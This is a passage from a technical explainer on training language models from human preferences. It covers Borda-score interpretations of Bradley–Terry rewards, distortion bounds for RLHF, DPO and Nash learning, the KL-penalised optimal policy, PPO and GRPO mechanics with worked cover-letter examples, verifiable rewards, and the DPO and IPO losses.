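The mythical user's ranking turns out to match an old voting rule. In the 18th century Jean-Charles de Borda proposed scoring candidates by how they do against all the others. The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative from the comparison data. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the Bradley–Terry reward puts responses in the same order. At the lowest point of the loss, nudging the reward of any response $y$ up or down makes no difference, and this requires the model's predicted average win rate for $y$ to equal the actual one:

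$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

where $z$ is a random alternative. The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. A real reward model scores all responses with one set of parameters, which can break even the most basic guarantee, that if every labeller prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases where this guarantee fails for a fitted reward that is linear in fixed features.

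Borda scores favour responses that many people find acceptable over those that some people love and others dislike. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate this with three equally common types of reader:

| Summary | Reader who wants length | Reader who wants brevity | Reader with a mild taste for the middle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
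| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, yet it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons and so gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this helps explain why some models feel like "the safe average", which people might otherwise attribute to deliberate safety training. This explanation is a prediction from the mathematics, however, and developers' instructions could also make models bland.

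A Borda score also depends on which alternatives are in the data. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited comparisons. This is more likely to matter with language models because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report that adding such copies can change the rewards of unrelated responses.

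To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of different political groups from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of options compared altered the Borda order on 306 of 1,519 questions (20%) and changed the top option on 136. The questions were multiple-choice, so the rate for chatbot responses could be quite different.

### How much satisfaction can be lost

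Gölz and colleagues ask how far a policy trained on comparisons can fall short of the best policy for the average user. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the user chooses between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{user } i \text{ prefers } y_1) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(u_i(y_1) - u_i(y_2))\big)$$

The number $\kappa$ sets how reliably choices follow utilities. When $\kappa$ is near zero, people choose almost at random, and when it is large, they nearly always pick the response they value more, even if the difference is small.

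Suppose that $\kappa = 10$ and that 60% of applicants value the finished letter at 0.3 and the question at 0. The other 40% value the letter at 0 and the question at 0.9, perhaps because they have an unusual career to explain. The first group chooses the letter 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so the letter wins about 57% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. But its average utility is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while the question's is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A policy that always writes the letter therefore provides half the average utility of one that always asks the question.

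The loss occurs because the logistic function flattens as the utility gap grows. The second group cares three times as much as the first, but its members can't choose the question more than 100% of the time. Noisier choices can reveal more about how strongly people feel. If $\kappa$ were 1, for example, the function would be almost straight over the relevant range and the letter would win only 46% of comparisons, so the better response would come out ahead.

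More data of the same kind would not help. If all applicants were alike and valued the letter about 0.03 more than the question, the letter would also win 57% of comparisons, and writing it would be right. With one anonymous comparison per person, the two populations produce identical data.

Distortion measures the damage. For a given population, it is the average utility of the best available policy divided by the average utility of the learned one, so a value of 1 is perfect and the cover-letter example has a distortion of 2. The distortion of a training method is the worst ratio it can produce in any population. For large $\kappa$, Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds:

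| Method | No limit on KL divergence | Policy must stay near a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about κ/2 | at least about κ/2 |
| Nash learning | about κ/2 | about κ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about κ, at most of order κ² | can grow exponentially with κ |

The first row applies to every method because, for some populations, comparisons give no information about which response is best. A small minority might value one response at 1, while everyone else values it at 0 and gets a tiny benefit from all the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison is an even split, so nothing in the data distinguishes the response with by far the highest average utility.

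Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies instead of fitting a reward. A policy wins when people prefer its response, and the goal is to find a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. This is useful when preferences form a cycle, with a majority preferring the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. No set of scores can represent a cycle, but a policy can mix the three responses. If one response beats every other, the resulting policy always gives that response. In the cover-letter example it would always write the letter, as it would under RLHF, so Nash learning's better guarantee doesn't always lead to better results.

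These are worst cases, and the distortion is smaller with realistic numbers. Gölz and colleagues consider users who pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, which makes $\kappa$ about 4.6. Nash learning then has a distortion of at most 2.34, so it achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. For RLHF with no limit on KL divergence, the upper bound is about 5.5.

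The exponential result for RLHF requires an unusual situation. Suppose response Z appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the reference model almost never produces it. The KL limit keeps the policy away from Z, which leaves X and Y. Their rewards depend mainly on how often each beat Z. A tiny group of people who love Y can give it the higher reward, even though X is far better for almost everybody.

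In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model causes the exponential growth. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. If the compared responses come from the reference model, RLHF with capped rewards has a distortion proportional to $\kappa$, the best possible apart from a constant factor. The 2026 paper's plain-language summary concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users differ. InstructGPT was probably close to the favourable case, since most of its comparisons used responses from supervised models and its reference model was also supervised. A developer who reuses a public preference dataset with an unrelated model has less reason to expect such a close match.

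Both analyses make strong simplifying assumptions. Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time, with a policy that can give any response any probability, and assume that everyone has the same $\kappa$. They also take average utility as the goal, which treats one person's 0.9 as worth three times another person's 0.3, an assumption that no comparison can confirm.

### Learning more about each person

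The simplest remedy is to ask each labeller more than once and record which answers came from the same person. In the divided population of applicants, one person's two independent comparisons of the letter and the question will match about 95% of the time. In the population where everyone leans slightly towards the letter, they will match 51% of the time. The two populations looked identical before, but they are easy to distinguish using pairs of answers. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of tastes. The time a labeller takes to decide can also indicate how strongly they feel.

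Shirali and colleagues use paired answers to estimate how much people disagree about each comparison, and add a correction to the DPO loss. The correction brings the policy closer to the one with the best average reward, but is still approximate. They also designed an exact loss for datasets in which every type of user labels every pair. This loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that, with more than three types, any exact loss of this kind must discard the disagreements.

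They tested the exact approach on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies trained with DPO. These gains are modest, and they required labels on which all three simulated users agreed. A more practical alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, though this requires training and storing several models. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also targets the average of users' utilities, with a method meant to recover only the direction of the reward and not its scale.

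A developer might prefer to help the worst-off users instead of the average one. But as noted earlier, comparisons depend only on differences in reward. They never show where one person's zero lies relative to another's, so they cannot by themselves show who is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that weighted averages are essentially the only way to combine rewards that avoids this problem. Labellers may also misreport their preferences to pull the model their way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites recent work on training methods that limit what they can gain by doing so.

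All these remedies still give everyone the same policy. If each applicant's type were known, the system could write the letter for the 60% and ask the question of the 40%, raising average utility to 0.54 from 0.36 for the best single response. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop a method for training one policy that takes account of a user's group memberships. It needs only one comparison from each person. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, even when the groups overlap. The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members share a favourite response.

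They tried the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning on the whole population's comparisons served that group worse than no training. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. The corresponding figures were 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

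Brodkey and colleagues' method requires developers to name the groups before training and to know which groups each user belongs to during training and use. The guarantee covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and the experiments used only four or six responses. The guarantee does not protect an applicant whose needs differ from those of every named group.

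## What does reinforcement learning with PPO optimise?

The last step of the classic pipeline trains the policy to score well on the reward model without moving too far from the supervised model. The objective used with PPO for InstructGPT has an exact solution, which is the policy that training moves towards, whether or not it gets there.

### Reward minus a penalty

For each prompt $x$, the best policy is the one that maximises

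$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the supervised model. $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response, even if another scored almost as well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains that the penalty prevents this collapse. The penalty also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

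Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. Their reference model was a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the demonstrations for two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Their supervised baseline was a separate model, fine-tuned for 16 epochs. The pretraining updates used for the final InstructGPT amount to a third term in this objective.

### The best possible policy

The solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in full, is a reweighted copy of the reference model:

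$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

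$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all the products by the same number, which cancels in the division. It therefore does not matter that comparisons leave the zero point of each prompt's rewards undefined. The formula also implies that training cannot introduce a response that the reference model would never give, because the reference model's probability for that response is zero, which makes the product zero whatever the reward.

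Suppose supervised fine-tuning has copied the demonstrators exactly, so the reference model writes the cover letter 80% of the time and asks the question 20% of the time. Labellers prefer the letter by three to one, so its reward is $\ln 3$ higher than the question's. The optimal policy's odds of writing the letter are the reference odds of four to one multiplied by $\exp(\ln 3/\beta) = 3^{1/\beta}$.

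| β | Reference odds multiplied by | Probability of letter | Probability of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 0.999996 | 0.000004 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy asks the question in about one of every 236,000 responses, although labellers preferred the question in a quarter of their comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning would have kept the demonstrators' proportions, but this objective is not designed to do so, and a moderate preference can nearly eliminate the less popular response.

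The penalty does little to prevent this because dropping an occasional habit adds little divergence. Never asking the question raises the average reward by 0.2 × 1.10, or 0.220, and produces a divergence of 0.223 nats. The penalty almost cancels the gain when $\beta$ is 1, but it is only 0.022 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

The penalty is stronger against text to which the reference model assigns very low probability. If the reference model gives some response a millionth of the letter's probability, that response needs a reward lead of 13.8$\beta$ to become equally likely. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, this is 0.28, still a small lead, equivalent to winning 57% of comparisons. But the divergence adds up over a whole response. If each token's log-probability has risen by 0.1 in a 300-token letter, the total is 30 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.6.

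These figures assume unlimited training and a policy that can give any response any probability. Real training is limited. InstructGPT's policies generated about 256,000 responses in this stage, so they probably ended up between the reference model and the optimum.

### From a formula to an algorithm

Developers can't compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. They also can't backpropagate the reward through the generated text, as they would with an ordinary loss, because choosing a token is a discrete step that can't be differentiated.

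Policy gradient methods avoid both problems by learning from samples. The policy writes responses, and training raises or lowers the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepSeekMath* that supervised fine-tuning has the same form, with a weight of 1 on every token and demonstrations in place of the policy's own samples. Reinforcement learning can also use negative weights, so the policy learns from its bad responses as well as its good ones.

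### One step of PPO

PPO repeats a cycle of sampling and updating. InstructGPT's training went through about 500 such cycles, each with five parts:

1. **Sample.** The policy writes responses to 512 prompts.
2. **Score.** The reward model gives each finished response a single number, which counts as the reward for its last token.
3. **Apply the KL penalty.** Every token, including the last, receives a reward of $-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.6, the penalty is 0.02 × log 1.2, or about 0.004. A token that the policy now finds less likely earns a small bonus. The sum over a response is $\beta$ times its change in log-probability, and the average over many responses is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.
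4. **Estimate advantages.** A second network, called the value network or critic, predicts how much reward is still to come from each point in the response. Comparing its predictions with the actual rewards gives each token an advantage.
5. **Update.** Training adjusts the policy using these advantages, with a limit on how far each token's probability has an incentive to move. It also adjusts the value network so that its predictions come closer to the rewards.

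The fourth part addresses the problem of assigning credit to individual tokens. A letter may contain several hundred tokens, but the reward model gives it only one score. For example, the value network might predict a score of 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.9 after a strong opening, and 0.4 after a paragraph that invents a qualification, and the finished letter might score 0.3. This simplified example counts the opening, the invented qualification and the ending as one token each and ignores the KL penalty.

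The prediction changed by +0.4, −0.5 and −0.1 over the three parts. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, combines such changes:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the value network's prediction just before token $t$, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage of each part of the letter is only its own change, which is +0.4 for the opening and −0.5 for the invented qualification. This assigns credit precisely if the value network is accurate. If $\lambda$ is 1, each part's advantage is the final score minus the prediction before it, which gives −0.2, −0.6 and −0.1. These advantages depend less on the value network, but they are noisier, and the strong opening now has a negative advantage because of the invented qualification. Developers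 often choose a value in between.

### The clipped update

A batch of samples is only a reliable guide to small changes in the policy that produced it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to reuse each batch for several updates, which often caused destructively large changes with earlier policy gradient methods. They compared each token's current probability with its probability when the policy sampled it. If $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two, PPO maximises the average of

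$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting of $\epsilon = 0.2$, which InstructGPT also used, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.2 when the policy sampled it and now has 0.3, so its ratio is 1.5. If its advantage is +1, the unclipped value is 1.5 and the clipped value is 1.2. PPO takes the smaller, 1.2, which stays the same if the ratio rises further, so there is no incentive to make the token even more likely. If its advantage is −1, the values are −1.5 and −1.2, and the smaller is −1.5. This one does depend on the ratio, so PPO keeps pushing the token's probability down. The same happens in reverse when the ratio is too low:

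| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | PPO uses | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no further push |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | pushed down |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | pushed up |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no further push |

Clipping therefore removes the incentive to push a helpful change beyond the clipping range, but still lets PPO undo a harmful one. The ratio can still leave the range because updates to other tokens also affect it.

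Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very bad result on one task. When they penalised KL divergence from the previous policy instead of clipping, the best average was 0.74.

In RLHF, clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from a fixed reference model. Even if clipping keeps the change in each cycle small, the policy could still end up very far from the reference model after 500 cycles.

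### Four networks and several ways to fail

PPO needs four networks at once, two of which it trains:

| Network | Purpose | Trained in this stage? | Parameters in the largest InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes responses | yes | 175 billion |
| Reference model | supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | no | 175 billion |
| Reward model | scores finished responses | no | 6 billion |
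| Value network | predicts the reward still to come | yes | 6 billion |

At two bytes per parameter, the policy and reference model alone need 700 gigabytes, not counting the other data that training must store. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model and value network small partly to save computation. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were also less stable to train, which made them a poor starting point for the value network. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter versions led to equally strong policies. In other projects, the value network is typically about as large as the policy.

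The value network often causes problems. It must make a prediction at every token, but the reward model usually scores only the last one, which Shao and colleagues suggest makes accurate predictions hard to learn. A value network that starts badly calibrated produces wrong advantages, and the policy learns from them before the predictions improve. *Li²SAO* (2026) treats these early errors as its central problem and describes pretraining the value network as an existing remedy. InstructGPT's value network began as a copy of the reward model, so it started with what the reward model had learned about good responses.

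Another problem is that developers often generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The ratio is then wrong before any update. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by ignoring any token whose ratio falls below 0.5 or above 5. A policy can also put so much probability on a few responses that its samples barely differ, which leaves almost nothing to compare. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about failed training runs, Verma recalls a search agent whose entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are, collapsed at step 30.

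### One prompt, one response

Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's training environment as a bandit. The term comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine, where each pull of the lever gives a payout and leaves the machine unchanged. In each episode, the policy receives a random customer prompt and writes one response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends.

Tokens within a response affect one another, which is why the value network is useful, but the episode ends with the response, before anyone can reply. If the response is a question asking the applicant what to stress, the reward model scores only that question, and no letter is written. A prompt can include earlier turns of a conversation, but these are fixed text that the policy cannot influence.

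PPO doesn't require the bandit set-up, which was a choice about the environment. Schulman and colleagues used PPO to train simulated robots that acted many times in each episode, and every action changed their next state.

### GRPO

Shao and colleagues, who worked on DeepSeek's mathematical models, removed the value network altogether. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. If $G$ responses receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

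$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the response gets the same advantage. In the earlier example, GRPO would penalise the strong opening and the invented qualification equally for the letter's low score. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio, but it subtracts the KL penalty directly from the objective instead of spreading it over the token rewards. As Lambert notes, GRPO keeps one less set of model weights in memory than PPO, though developers usually need many more samples per prompt; Shao and colleagues used 64.

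Dividing by the standard deviation changes what GRPO optimises. Suppose the policy writes three letters and one question, with rewards of 1.10 for each letter and 0 for the question. The average is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each letter gets an advantage of +0.58 and the question gets −1.73. If the letters had scored only 0.01 more than the question, the advantages would be the same. GRPO would therefore penalise the question equally whether labellers barely preferred the letter or preferred it by three to one. Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves out the division for this kind of reason.

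When every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that if the policy always or never solves a problem, only the KL term therefore contributes to the gradient for that problem. A common fix is to keep sampling until the batch contains enough groups with mixed results.

GRPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The model also improved on tests unlike its training questions. When Shao and colleagues gave it several attempts at each problem, its most common answer was correct more often than before, but the share of problems it solved at least once did not rise. Reinforcement learning seemed to make the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

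We would expect this from the formula for the optimum, which only reweights responses the reference model can already give. In principle, reweighting could make even a very rare solution common, but in practice training can only reinforce solutions that appear in the samples. One 2024 experiment with a small model does not show how far much longer training can go.

Researchers have since corrected several of GRPO's weaknesses. Verma lists DAPO, which adds a looser upper clipping limit and dynamic sampling, and GSPO, which computes one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. This change prevents a kind of collapse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Dr. GRPO removes a bias towards longer responses.

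### Rewards from automatic checkers

Developers often use GRPO with a different kind of reward, which comes from a program that checks the model's output. The program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or run code against tests. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a way to improve reasoning when a program can check correctness.

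The algorithm and the source of the reward are separate choices. Shao and colleagues scored responses with a reward model whose training data they built by checking answers. DeepSeek later used GRPO for V3, a general assistant, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences and raising benchmark scores. PPO can also use rewards from an answer checker instead of a reward model.

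The goal depends on the reward. A reward model estimates which response a labeller would choose, so RLHF optimises predicted approval. If a checker instead gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is the chance of passing. With this reward, if the reference model passes 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy passes more than 99.9% of the time.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of every passing response by the same factor, so qualities the checker doesn't measure stay equally common among passing responses. If half of the reference model's correct solutions explain their working clearly, half of the optimal policy's will too. A clear correct solution gets the same reward as a confusing one, though a human labeller comparing the two would probably prefer the clear one.

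The case for the KL penalty is also weaker with a checker. A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's text moves away from the data the reward model was trained on, but a program that compares two numbers does not. Wei, Pu and colleagues used an objective with no KL term in all their experiments. Developers may still want the penalty to preserve variety or to protect abilities that the checker does not test. Checkers can also have loopholes.

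No program can decide whether a cover letter suits the applicant. A program could count the words or confirm that the letter names the employer, but training on those checks alone would only teach the model to pass them. Consistent with this, the 2026 version of Srivastava and Aggarwal's survey finds that RLHF remains dominant for alignment, while training with automatic checkers has produced large gains in step-by-step reasoning.

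### PPO in late 2026

In open-source work, GRPO and related methods have largely replaced the original form of PPO. Wei, Pu and colleagues write that the open-source community mostly stopped using value networks after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, achieved strong results with GRPO. *CRAFT* (2026), an applied paper on mobile networks, calls GRPO the de facto choice for training reasoning. These descriptions don't cover the closed laboratories.

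*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), by contrast, calls PPO and its variants the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, but it counts GRPO among those variants, so the two accounts are compatible. Most of PPO's design is still in use, including sampling from the current policy and limiting each update. Developers dropped the value network, but it was returning by 2026. *Bringing Value Models Back* found that methods with a value network learned more from each sample.

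The strongest reason for its return is the growth of agents that work through many steps. Running 16 long attempts at one task uses a lot of compute, and if some take much longer than others, the group can't be compared until the slowest finishes. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids groups by taking one attempt per task. It uses a value network as the baseline and updates that network more often than the policy. PPO has changed too. *Start Classifying* (2026) lists common additions for reasoning tasks, such as different upper and lower clipping limits, value pretraining and even GRPO's group sampling.

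Wei, Pu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They gave both methods the same update rule, so the only major difference was how each estimated advantages. They varied the batch size (the number of responses or attempts per update) across more than 1,200 training runs. The 96 runs with language models covered mathematics problems answered in a single response and agents that worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. A program checked the results in both cases.

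PPO outperformed GRPO with small batches, where a value network helps to compensate for having few, noisy rewards. In mathematics, the best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points higher than GRPO with 4 or 16 responses per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. With terminal agents, GRPO needed larger batches to match PPO. PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

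The value network also takes computation, but with small batches it reduced the total needed. One version of PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO reached the same accuracy as PPO with 18–29% less computation. The models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and each terminal configuration had only one training run, so the exact crossover points may not apply elsewhere. The results suggest that developers with large batches and short tasks lose little by dropping the value network, while those training agents on long, expensive tasks have a good reason to keep it.

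## How does DPO learn from preferences without a reward model?

PPO uses a reward model, a value network and new responses generated throughout training to move the policy towards an optimum whose formula is already known. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses that formula to train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without fitting a separate reward model or generating responses during training.

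### Turning the optimum around

For a given reward, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is the reweighted reference model, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. PPO starts with a reward and searches for this policy. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

$$r = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta\log Z$$

This looks useless at first, because developers can't compute $Z$. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z$, so it cancels and leaves $\beta$ times the difference between two log-ratios:

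$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\big], \qquad \ell(y) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where every probability is for the same prompt $x$.

The logistic function of this difference is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and it now depends only on two policies. The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. This gives each response an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive if the response is now more likely than it was under the reference model. DPO fits the implicit rewards to the labellers' choices with the same loss as a reward model:

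$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. The difference between the two implicit rewards is called the margin.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the comparisons nor the optimal policy. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) add that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even if people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided the best-fitting reward is finite. DPO therefore has the same problems as RLHF in fitting one reward to many people, including that the result depends on which alternatives are in the data. The two methods may still produce different models in practice.

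DPO needs two networks, the policy and the reference model, while PPO needs four. DPO also never calculates a KL divergence. The KL penalty acts only through the reference model's probabilities in the loss.

### What each update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

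Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so the two terms in the bracket raise the log-probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses would have only the first term.

The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability under the implicit rewards that the rejected response is preferred. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 if the policy ranks the pair incorrectly by a large margin, and shrinks towards 0 as the policy learns the correct ranking. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate. The remaining factor, $\beta$, scales the whole update and sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given reward margin.

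In the cover-letter example, the reference model writes the letter 80% of the time and asks the question 20% of the time, and labellers prefer the letter in 75% of comparisons. Let $\beta$ be 0.5. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Every pair has a weight of 0.5, but three times as many pairs favour the letter, so its probability rises. The loss is lowest at these values:

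| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log of the ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.8 | 0.973 | +0.196 | +0.098 |
| Question | 0.2 | 0.027 | −2.001 | −1.001 |

The margin is 1.099, or $\ln 3$, so the predicted preference is 75%, which matches the labellers' rate. The loss is 0.56, the same minimum as the reward model's. Pairs that favour the letter now have a weight of 0.25, and pairs that favour the question have a weight of 0.75. Since the first kind is three times as common, their gradients cancel. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that an update makes a response more likely if its true win rate is higher than the one the model implies.

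The policy now writes the letter with probability 0.973, which is also the optimum for RLHF with this $\beta$. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the optimal odds as the reference odds multiplied by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the true chance that labellers prefer the letter. This is why a policy that predicts a 75% preference writes the letter 97% of the time.

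### When every label agrees

If every recorded label favours the letter, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$ for every pair, so any increase in the margin lowers it. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the loss is 0.29 when the letter's probability is 0.973 and 0.02 when it is 0.9999. It keeps falling towards zero as the question's probability goes to zero, without reaching a minimum. Raising $\beta$ to 5 makes the loss small much sooner, which slows training down, but training still pushes the question's probability towards zero. So $\beta$, which is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model, no longer determines where the policy ends up.

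This situation is common, because preference datasets often have only one label per pair. Even with three independent labels, a true preference of 75% for the letter would produce three votes for it 42% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also point out that when there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will never win. DPO pushes their probability towards zero, although the data contain very little evidence about them.

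The same problem arises in principle with a reward model, since an infinite reward gap best fits unanimous labels. In practice, developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so the gap stays finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. For example, if the fitted gap were 3 and $\beta$ were 5, the best policy would write the letter 88% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

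Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the response's Borda score, its chance of beating a random alternative. This always lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot become infinite. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows, the best policy is again a reweighted reference model, with the Borda score in place of the reward. The loss for a pair becomes a squared error:

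$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \left(g_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

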